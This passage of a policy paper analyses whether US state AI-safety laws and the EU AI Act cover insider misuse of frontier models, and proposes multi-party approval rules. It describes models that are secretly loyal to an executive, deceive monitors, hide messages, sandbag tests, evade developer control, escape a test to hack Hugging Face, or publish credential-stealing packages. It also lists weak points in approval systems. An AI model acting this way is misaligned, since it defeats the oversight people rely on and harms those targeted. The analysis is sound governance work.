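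The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. A secretly loyal model might steer thousands of contracts towards its beneficiary's businesses and cost customers more than $1 billion over several years, without any one contract costing close to that much. A state attorney general could argue that the secret training was the single incident that caused all the losses. But the text describes an incident "involving a frontier model doing" something on the list, which suggests that the incident is the model's conduct, not the engineers' earlier training of it.

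The first item on the list is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It applies no matter how closely a person directs the model, so it would cover an executive who had the model design a pathogen. Drones and hacking tools, which Davidson and colleagues regard as likely instruments of a coup, are not among these weapons.

The second item covers cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. It applies only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Bribery, illegal surveillance, election fraud and rebellion are not on the list. The third item is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

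The definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions. The first covers information a model provides if much the same information is publicly available elsewhere. The second covers harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute. The third covers "lawful activity of the federal government". An executive who lends the model to a federal agency for a lawful operation therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the statutory definition, whatever the operation does. This exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or anything a state or foreign government does. However, people may disagree about whether an operation is lawful just when it matters.

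### The four cases under this definition

None of the four test cases, as first described, clearly involves a catastrophic risk.

The hidden-loyalty case comes closest to being covered, because the definition includes risks as well as harms that have already happened. Whether the definition applies depends on what the model has been secretly trained to do. Suppose the chief executive's model will run a power company's control systems and has learned to attack them, unsupervised, whenever this would help the executive. That is arguably a foreseeable and material risk of a cyberattack that could injure many people. If the model has only learned to praise the executive's companies and hide bad news about them, the definition does not apply.

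In the private-use case, searching for weaknesses in a competitor's computers does not yet harm anyone. Breaking in would be a cyberattack, but most break-ins cause far less than $1 billion in damage. Threatening the regulator with the damaging file could be extortion, which is on the list, but it would not injure fifty people. If the file contains only what anyone could find in public records, the exclusion for public information also applies.

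The instruction-change case involves a slanted chatbot whose answers millions of people may read, but misleading them is not one of the listed harms. Reflecting a founder's politics is not listed either, so the laws also don't cover the open-direction case. A legislature worried about regulating opinions would probably want to exclude that case.

### When a person directs the crime

The private-use case becomes harder if the damage is large. Suppose the executive's team uses the model to break into a competitor's network and destroys $2 billion worth of data and equipment. The attack is on the list and the damage passes the threshold, so whether it is covered depends on whether the attack had "meaningful human oversight".

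On an ordinary reading, the crimes clause does not cover the attack if the team picks the targets, reads the results and approves each step, because people are supervising the model throughout. The clause may well apply if the executive sets a goal on Friday evening and leaves a group of AI agents to pursue it over the weekend. Oddly, the definition therefore covers an insider who neglects the agents more easily than one who directs every step. Unsupervised work is common, because people review very little of what agents do.

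A wider reading is defensible. Oversight usually means review by somebody who might stop the conduct, so a person who wants the crime to succeed may not provide "meaningful" oversight. California's legislature wrote that it was concerned about "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions, and it told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. An attorney general could reasonably argue that exempting the most deliberate crimes defeats one of those purposes.

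The narrower reading still fits the words better. The clause mentions intervention and supervision as well as oversight, and an executive who directs each step is intervening and supervising in the everyday sense. The weapons clause still covers malicious users, so the legislature's concern about them has an effect even if the crimes clause leaves them out. The limit also makes sense because prosecutors can charge a person who directs a crime under ordinary criminal law, whereas when a model acts alone, there may be nobody with the necessary intent. The wider reading is even weaker in New York and Illinois. New York's statement of purpose does not mention malicious uses, Illinois enacted no statement of purpose, and neither state told its courts to interpret the law liberally.

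That explanation justifies leaving punishment to the criminal law, but the three state laws are about preparation. If the definition excludes supervised attacks, a developer can publish a safety plan that omits the possibility of its own executives carrying one out.

### Whether a model that obeys its chief executive evades its developer

The control clause might fill this gap, since it does not mention human oversight. Suppose a company's board has forbidden anyone to use the unrestricted model for operations against outsiders, but the chief executive orders the model to carry one out anyway. The model obeys and hides the work from the company's monitors, and more than 50 people are hurt. It is unclear whether the model was "evading the control of its frontier developer".

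A model that follows the chief executive and deceives the monitoring staff has arguably escaped the developer's control. A frontier developer is a "person" that trained a frontier model, and here that person is the company. The company is legally separate from its chief executive, whose authority comes from the board and has limits. Courts already recognise that an officer who acts entirely against the company may not be acting for it. Similarly, a security guard who helps the manager rob the bank has stopped working for the bank. The clause also refers to the control of the "developer or user". Read literally, it applies if the model escapes the control of either one, even if the executive, as the user, has full control.

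The opposite argument is that "evading" suggests a model getting away from people, while this model is doing what a person told it to do. Companies can act only through people, and the chief executive normally has authority to give the company's systems orders. If disobeying a board's policy were enough, a model might "evade control" whenever an employee used it in breach of company rules. The phrase also probably comes from concern about "loss of control", a term in California's findings that, in discussions of AI safety, usually means that no human can direct or stop the system.

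A court would probably find the first argument more persuasive in the hidden-loyalty case than in the private-use case. A model with a secret loyalty keeps serving the executive when the company's proper representatives tell it to do something else, and it conceals this. In the private-use case, the model answers people who have permission to use it. The argument would be stronger there if the model had helped the executive get past a lock that the board had built to require several people's approval.

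New York and Illinois define "person" to include an individual and any "group of persons acting in concert". On a literal reading, an executive and two engineers who start a secret training run could therefore be a frontier developer. They would then owe some of the statutory duties, but a model that followed their instructions would not be evading its developer's control. A court would more likely treat the company as the developer, since it owns the computers and employs the engineers.

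### Critical safety incidents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within days. All three laws list the same four kinds of incident. The harm thresholds are lower than for catastrophic risk, and for some kinds a single injury is enough.

The first kind, which sounds most like insider seizure, is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, unauthorized modification of them, or their "exfiltration" (copying them out of the company). It counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a company discovered that two engineers had secretly trained its best model to favour the chief executive, it would have nothing to report under this heading until somebody was hurt. The same would be true if someone copied the weights to a foreign government's servers.

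The word "unauthorized" is as hard to apply here as in the federal hacking law, because the engineers in the hidden-loyalty case had the chief executive's approval. The wording does not cover the instruction-change case at all, because the employee edited a system prompt and not the weights.

California uses a wider definition in a separate chapter on employees, where unauthorized modification counts if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage of any amount. This definition does not require the company to report anything to the state. It mainly helps determine which staff have special protection when they raise concerns, because the protection covers those responsible for the risk of such incidents. Illinois protects a similar group but uses the narrow definition to identify it.

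The second kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, so all the limits in the definition of catastrophic risk apply to it too. The third is loss of control of a model, when it results in death or bodily injury. The laws don't define loss of control, and the earlier arguments about a model that obeys the developer's chief executive also apply here.

The fourth kind is the most promising for covering a secretly loyal model, because it requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. If a model secretly loyal to the chief executive notices that an automated monitor is reading its work and disguises a message it is sending on the executive's behalf, it has deceived the company's monitoring. The executive's approval does not change what the monitoring staff saw. A model that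 deliberately performs badly on a test of its hacking ability, in order to stay out of a restricted category, would probably qualify too.

It is less clear whether the clause covers a dormant loyalty, where a model behaves normally until its beneficiary gives a signal. The clause concerns what the model does, and the model may have used no deceptive technique before the signal, since the deception up to then is the engineers' work.

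The clause is also limited to deception that happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible for ordinary safety research, since companies would otherwise have to report every test in which they provoke a model into lying. But investigators would most likely find a secret loyalty through such a test, for example by making the model believe that nobody was watching and that the chief executive needed help. Their finding would not be a reportable incident unless they also caught the model deceiving its monitors in real work.

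The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds and the three listed causes apply here too. A model that hides its readiness to sabotage military networks for the executive would meet this condition, but one that hides its habit of recommending the executive's companies would not. The four test cases therefore plausibly involve a critical safety incident before anyone suffers harm only if the model actively conceals a dangerous loyalty. Even then, someone at the company other than the three insiders would have to discover the concealment.

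New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. If an insider seized control of a model, the company could use this provision to blame a rogue executive, and the law provides civil penalties only against the company.

### Capable models below the computing threshold

All these definitions, except those in California's employee chapter, apply only to frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers). It would take 50,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, about 23 days to reach that total. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so training that inserted a secret loyalty would count towards it.

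Legislatures chose computing power because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. This choice began to look much weaker in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations.

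A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that the computing threshold alone can miss capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, which get more ability from the same amount of computing. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

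The companies probably remain covered. California and New York define a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so training one is enough. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, which the statutes also count. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed the threshold. Illinois covers a person who "trains" a frontier model, so a company that had stopped training models above the threshold might argue that the Illinois law no longer applied to it.

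A large developer's safety framework must cover its frontier models, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves one. In the private-use case, the executive could choose a highly capable model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, too few for it to count as a frontier model. Nothing the team did with it could be a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident under the main definitions, even if thousands of people died. The company would still be a frontier developer, but its duties would relate only to its other models.

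California's employee chapter avoids part of this problem, perhaps by accident. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models, meaning broadly trained general-purpose models of any size. An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer could therefore be protected for reporting a danger from the smaller model, even though the company had no duty to report it to the state. Illinois uses the frontier-model definition for both employee protection and company reporting.

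Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the proposal more credible, but further gains in efficiency would let capable models fall below the new threshold as well.

Legislators could instead define frontier models by what they can do. Such a definition would follow the danger more closely, but a company would have to finish training and testing a model before knowing whether the law covered it. A secretly loyal model could also escape the definition by deliberately performing badly in the tests. An operation count avoids this problem if somebody can check it, but outsiders mostly can't at present because companies usually keep these figures secret. Nesov estimated that training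 one family of Claude models took about three times the threshold, but Anthropic's later disclosure suggested that some of them were below it. The best definition might cover any model that meets either the capability test or the operation threshold.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, taking into account how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify them. The legislature would have to pass any change. The yearly review does not have to cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, so the department could recommend a new computing threshold without considering insiders. New York and Illinois require officials to report recommended updates to any part of the law, which gives those officials more room to raise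 the risk from insiders.

### A clause on insider misuse

A legislature that wanted to cover insiders would not need a new statute. It could add a definition to the existing ones, along these lines:

> "Insider misuse" means that a person who has access to a foundation model, or authority over people who do, knowingly (1) uses the model, or changes its weights, standing instructions or safeguards, to advance the interests of a particular person or group; (2) does so without the informed approval of the developer's board or a body the board has designated; and (3) conceals this from the people responsible for overseeing the model, or evades their review.

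The clause would have little effect as a fourth item on the list of causes of catastrophic risk, because the casualty and damage thresholds would still apply. It would do more as a fifth kind of critical safety incident that requires no injury, because the company would then have to report a secret loyalty it discovered even if the model had not yet harmed anyone. If the clause referred to foundation models, an executive could not escape it by choosing a model below the computing threshold.

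This definition would cover the hidden-loyalty case, and also the private-use case if the team hid its work. It would cover an employee who skipped a required review to change a chatbot's instructions if the change served a particular person or group. That would be easy to show for an instruction to ignore criticism of Elon Musk, but harder for the instruction that made Grok talk about South Africa, because it is not obvious whose interests that served. The founder in the open-direction case conceals nothing and so would remain free to give the model political opinions.

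The main objection is vagueness. Every decision about a product advances somebody's interests, and a chief executive with shares in the company benefits whenever the model sells well. Confidential projects are normal in business. An engineer who used an internal model to prepare for a job interview without mentioning it might technically meet all three conditions. Careful companies would report trivial matters, and cautious employees might avoid legitimate work that looked secretive.

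New York's experience shows that this kind of objection can change a law. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she complained in her memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was objecting to the bill's general duties, not to anything about insiders, but a broad clause on misuse would invite the same response.

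A court would probably tolerate a vague definition more readily than a governor would. Under the US Constitution, a law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed more leeway when the penalties are civil, as they are in all three states, and observed that a law is less vague if it requires the violator to have acted knowingly. The existing definitions also rely on the terms "meaningful human oversight", "cyberattack" and "loss of control", which the statutes do not define.

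Rather than rely on judges to be lenient, the drafters could exclude trivial personal use and require a report only if the misuse gave somebody a substantial advantage over the company, its customers or a public authority. They could also list acts that always count, such as training a model to treat a particular person differently without recording it, or removing safeguards for selected users and switching off the logs. Staff would find a list much easier to follow than a general test about whose interests an act serves. But insiders would also read the list and look for a method it left out, so the drafters would have to keep the general definition too.

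## Whether European Union law reaches models used only inside the company

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lacks the minimum number of deaths and the billion-dollar threshold that keep most insider misuse outside the American state laws. But its relevant duties apply to companies that place a model "on the market", and an executive's team working with an unreleased model has not obviously offered it to anyone.

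### Duties for the most capable models

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models and adds stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a model on other grounds, such as its test results or its reach in the European market, as *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. If an executive chose a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the Act's presumption would cover it even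 though the main American definitions would not.

Article 55 places four duties on providers, the companies that develop these models and place them on the market. They must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The duties bind American as well as European companies that place the model on the Union market.

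### Arguments over internal use

A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there. Making a model available means supplying it for use or distribution in that market as part of a commercial activity, even for free.

The best argument that the AI Act does not cover internal use of models is the wording of Article 2, which distinguishes models from systems. A model is essentially the weights, while a system is a working tool built around them. The Act applies to anyone who places a system on the market or "puts it into service", which expressly includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. For models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. The legislature evidently knew how to cover internal use and did so only for systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research group Apollo Research, treated "putting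 into service" as a reference to internal deployment, but that reading alone does not extend the Act to models used internally.

A later Apollo analysis, Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), offers a way around this problem. It points out that employees seldom work with bare weights. To make a model useful, a company connects it to software, files and computing power, and so builds a system. According to Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The team in the private-use case would need such a system to search a competitor's computers. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would perversely apply the Act to internal tools built on weak, specialised models but not to those built on the strongest ones.

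This argument relies heavily on a recital. Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot override them. Recital 97 also contains an exemption for a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that frontier models never qualify for the exemption, or only that they don't qualify once they are on the market. The first reading fits the word "always" better, and it also fits the recital's stated reason, which is how much harm these models could do.

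The European Commission's guidelines turn the exemption into a test for when internal use counts as placing a model on the market. According to their list of examples, which the law firm Freshfields reproduces, it counts when the model is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot arguably meets the first condition. The private-use case could meet the second, because a secret file on a Belgian regulator affects that person's privacy. But it would be strange to treat spying on an official as placing a product on the market, and a court might refuse to do so. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the Commission acknowledges, but they show how it intends to enforce the Act.

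One of the AI Act's two research exceptions, Article 2(6), excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because the preamble distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction and regulates small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions more lightly. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study deception would be exempt, while a system that improves the company's training methods would not. Pistillo concedes that the comparison is imperfect because some purely scientific projects are enormous. Even if an executive labels the private team's work "research", a general-purpose model that the team also uses against rivals is not solely for research.

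Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that happen before a model goes on the market or into service. The engineers in the hidden-loyalty case do all their training in that period. But the duty to assess systemic risk covers the whole life of a model that the company later releases, including its development, so the Commission can ask what happened during training once the company offers the secretly loyal model to European customers. The dispute over internal use matters little in this case unless the chief executive keeps the model inside the company.

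Geography is a bigger obstacle when the company keeps the model for its own use. Putting a system into service for that purpose counts under the Act only if the use is "in the Union", and Pistillo finds it unclear how courts will interpret that phrase. If an American company's staff in Paris use the model, the Act plausibly applies. If the whole team is in San Francisco and its targets are American, the Act probably does not apply. It would be more likely to reach the team if the model were merely a less restricted version of one the company sells in Europe, because the company's duties for the public version would cover the development of both.

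### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

These questions arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. No insider had ordered the attack. Andrš (2026) noted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. He argued that companies cannot assume the Act exempts such models.

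OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think the reporting duty applied mainly because the incident also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. In their view, Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model, which could not have triggered the duty on its own. In the private-use case, the team would use only an unreleased model, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

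The Act probably covers a frontier model that a company uses widely for its ordinary business, at least if some of the company's staff are in Europe. It is much less likely to cover a model that only a small team in America uses, which is the more dangerous arrangement.

### Whether a seizure of control is a systemic risk

If a model is covered, its provider must assess systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is far broader than that of "catastrophic risk" in the American state laws, and it can include political harm. The danger from an insider depends on the model's capabilities, because a chief executive gains little from the secret loyalty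 of a weak model. This answers a possible objection from companies that the danger comes from a person rather than from those capabilities.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail to the definition. Its Safety and Security chapter requires companies that sign it to always assess four specified risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

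The cyber offence category covers private use of a model if the team plans large and sophisticated attacks. The category's description includes models that enable people to attack, so it has no equivalent of the American exclusion for crimes committed under human supervision. A single search for weaknesses in one competitor's network would probably be too small to qualify.

Harmful manipulation best matches the hidden-loyalty case. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions, and mentions influence that people cannot reasonably detect. This description closely fits a popular model that quietly steers its users towards the chief executive's interests, but not a model that is built only to sabotage a network on a signal.

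Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In both cases the executive can still do all three, although the board may not be able to. Whether this is a loss of control depends on whose control counts, as it does under the control clause in the American laws. The executive has a stronger argument that control has not been lost under the word "humans" than under the American phrase "its frontier developer".

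None of the four specified risks describes an insider seizing control as such. That danger falls under the open-ended category, which requires signatories to look for other systemic risks to public safety, fundamental rights and society. An appendix gives concentration of power as one example. But the company decides which of these further risks its model poses, and the people who do that work report to the executives they would have to suspect. The AI Office could help by publicly naming insider seizure as a risk, because signatories must take its communications into account when they list possible risks.

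### What the Code requires and who has signed it

The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed must still meet the Article 55 duties and show in some other way that it does. The Commission has said that for signatories it will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code.

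| Subject | What the Act requires of every provider of a model with systemic risk | What the Code adds for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Insider threats | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Background checks, restricted access to unreleased weights, checks for tampered training data |
| Responsibility for risk | No specific rule | Named responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking risks |
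| Documentation | Technical documentation, available to the AI Office on request | A detailed report on each model before release |
| Serious incidents | A report "without undue delay" | First reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The security measures address insiders directly. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection against insider threats alongside protection of unreleased weights. These measures would make it harder for an engineer to copy or alter a model alone, and a check for tampered training data might expose the hidden-loyalty scheme if someone outside the scheme ran it. But the Code's security commitment concerns unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, so, like American hacking law, it offers little against an executive who can authorise the access. Background checks on the engineers would not help either if they did nothing wrong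 except obey the chief executive.

The rules on responsibility could do more. They separate the senior managers who run the risky work from the people who oversee it, who may be a committee of the board. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reads the Code as placing oversight at senior management level where appropriate, which would give no protection if the senior manager were the one trying to seize control. The Code does not give the overseers a veto over a particular training run or require an outside body like the oversight board Apollo has proposed.

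Insiders would have more to hide in the model report, which must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. The report must also describe the versions that the company sells or uses and how their safeguards differ. An accurate report would therefore mention the unrestricted version that a private team relied on, though not necessarily what the team did with it. The company must also specify in the report how it intends the model to behave, so the conspirators in the hidden-loyalty case would have to let the company file a false specification.

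Incident reporting depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which the legislature wrote for AI systems and never adapted to models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Bastians and Herbosch explain that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude most cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines and the Code fill this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code allows five days for a first report of such a breach.

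In the private-use case, a successful break-in at a competitor could be such a breach, and a file on a European official might seriously violate the official's fundamental rights. Preparing to break in or to compile the file would not count. In the hidden-loyalty case, the discovery of the loyalty would not clearly be an incident until the loyalty had led to one of the listed harms, although a fundamental-rights violation requires no injury. Companies may also interpret the reporting duty narrowly. In a separate incident in May 2026, which OpenAI did not report, its agents flooded the public software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords.

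### Employees who report breaches

The authorities would probably have to learn of an insider's concealed scheme from a colleague. The EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends that protection to breaches of the Act. The protection covers employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and former staff. They may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and the employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them for it. If a worker sues over harm suffered after reporting a breach, the employer must prove that it acted for a reason other than the report. People who go to the press have protection only in narrower circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

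The Directive protects workers who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a law on the list, even if they were mistaken. This matters while lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers internal use. An engineer in Dublin who reported the private team could remain protected if a court later decided that the Act had never applied to its model.

The reported breach must also be a breach of EU law. Training a secret loyalty into a model is not in itself an offence under the AI Act, so an engineer would do better to report what follows from it, such as a risk assessment that omits the loyalty or a false model report. The Directive operates through the national laws of the member states, so someone in San Francisco probably could not use European law to get their job back if fired for reporting. They can still send information to the AI Office, which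 has a confidential channel for people who work with model providers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a company for obstruction alone, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Officials may also question staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Questioning could be more useful than testing in the hidden-loyalty case, since two engineers know the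 secret.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 but did not weaken these powers. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and added two prohibited practices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, notes that the amendments rolled back no rules already in force, which include the duties on general-purpose models. The amendments did not settle whether the Act applies to internal use.

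The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The answer will also affect insiders, because if a company argues that the law doesn't cover its internal models, an executive who wants to keep their use secret could make the same argument.

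The office has limited means of finding a scheme on its own. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In the private-use case, there would be no such post to alert the office. If the office did discover the team, the company could first dispute whether the Act applied to the model. The company and its shareholders, not the executive, would bear any fine.

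## Requiring more than one person to approve dangerous actions

An approval rule applies before anyone misuses a model, while fines and incident reports usually come afterward. An engineer who needs other people's agreement cannot secretly retrain a model alone, and neither can a chief executive if the rule covers executives.

### What counts as multi-party authorization

Multi-party authorization is a rule that a specified action cannot happen until two or more designated people have approved it. This is stricter than consultation, in which a chief executive has to ask the safety team for its opinion but may ignore the answer. It also differs from later review. A committee that reviews last month's changes to a model may find and reverse a bad one, but people may have relied on the altered model for weeks by then. Ordinary access control determines who may enter a system but lets everyone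 inside act alone.

Drafters also have to decide whether the person making the request counts as one of the two. In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier model security* called for "two-party control" of every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Under that proposal, an employee who wants access needs one other person's agreement. A stricter rule would require two approvers besides the person asking. Neither version stops the hidden-loyalty case if the conspirators may approve one another's requests, because the chief executive and the two engineers are enough people to satisfy either rule. The approvers therefore have to come from outside the group that wants the change.

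### Actions a statute could cover

Most work on a model is harmless even if one person does it alone. A statute could require more than one person to approve five kinds of action that an insider would need for a serious scheme, and exempt similar everyday work.

| Action | When a statute could require approval | What staff could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weights or training data | The model is in public or wide internal use, or in training for such use | Experiment on models that nobody else will rely on |
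| Removing safeguards | Somebody wants a version that refuses nothing, or wants to switch off filters or monitoring for chosen users | Make routine adjustments to filters |
| Altering standing instructions | The change affects a live public product | Write and test drafts |
| Copying weights | Somebody wants a complete copy in a new place | Let software make its usual copies inside an approved data centre |
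| Starting a large private run | The project uses more than a set amount of computing and the usual reviewers cannot see it | Run projects that the usual reviewers can see |

A "run" here includes using a model as well as training one. The team in the private-use case would therefore need two approvals, one for the version without safeguards and one for the computing power to run it for months. In the instruction-change case, the employee would need approval before the new prompt went live. The rule would do little in the open-direction case, because the founder acts publicly, the approvers might well agree, and the rule doesn't settle which political opinions a model should express.

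The rule should apply only to actions that increase danger. Any one authorized person should be able to shut down a model, restore a safeguard or undo a change to its instructions, because waiting for a second person's approval would prolong any harm.

### From a written policy to a lock

Suppose a company's handbook forbids changing the main model's weights without two approvals. An engineer emails two colleagues, waits for them to agree, then logs in and makes the change. The computer that stores the weights would have accepted the change without those emails, so the policy works only as long as the engineer obeys it. xAI's review process for Grok's prompts failed when someone bypassed it.

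People break written rules by accident too. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that companies enforce security policies through code wherever they can. As an example of such accidents, it cites the millions of emails that people sent to addresses ending in .ml, Mali's domain, instead of .mil, the US military's.

A company could build the approval rule into its computers along these lines:

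1. Nobody has standing permission to change the weights, including the chief executive and the people who administer the system.
2. The engineer files a request that identifies the new version by its hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Altering the file changes the code. For a training run, the request identifies the training code and data, because the new weights do not exist yet.
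3. The system picks the approvers and sends them the request with the engineer's reasons.
4. Each approver signs with a physical security key, so that a stolen password is not enough.
5. The system checks the signatures and opens access for that one change, for a limited time.
6. The computers that run the model refuse to load any version that lacks an approval.

Parts of the last step already exist. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a working prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic said it worried that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to make it serve their own goals. The check would expose a swapped model, but not a loyalty that insiders had trained into the approved weights.

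Any approval requirement has weak points, and an insider is likely to know them. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass approval for security-related code by using a "force submit" button, opening the files directly, or exploiting a known flaw in the software. It also warns about emergency access, which is common in systems that require several approvals and is often less protected than normal access. An executive who can declare an emergency can use it to avoid the usual approvals. The approval software needs the same protection as the model weights, because an administrator who can rewrite it alone can remove the requirement and then take the dangerous action without approval.

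Under *Van Buren*, a built-in lock also makes it easier to prosecute an insider who gets around it.

### Why the choice of approvers matters more than their number

The risk of collusion depends heavily on who chooses the approvers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of a company's staff would knowingly help an executive misuse a model. If the system draws two approvers at random from a large staff, the chance that both would collude is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

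Now suppose the executive may pick one approver from a list of 50 people. If each person has a 95% chance of being unwilling, the chance that all 50 are unwilling is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the list includes at least one willing person about 92% of the time. Requiring a second approver helps little if the executive may pick both, because the list includes at least two willing people about 72% of the time. The executive still has to work out who is willing, but a chief executive may have hired many of the people on the list.

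Random assignment works only if the executive cannot withdraw a refused request and resubmit it to get new approvers. An executive who could do this would have about a 22% chance of getting two willing approvers within 100 attempts. One refusal should therefore block the request until somebody outside the executive's control has reviewed it, and later approvers should see that a colleague refused.

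The figure of 1 in 400 also holds only if the two approvers decide independently. If they are friends and have the same manager, one may follow the other. Suppose that when one approver agrees to collude, the other also agrees half the time. The chance that both collude is then 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 in 40, which is ten times as high. Drawing the approvers from different departments, and having each decide before learning the other's answer, would reduce this danger.

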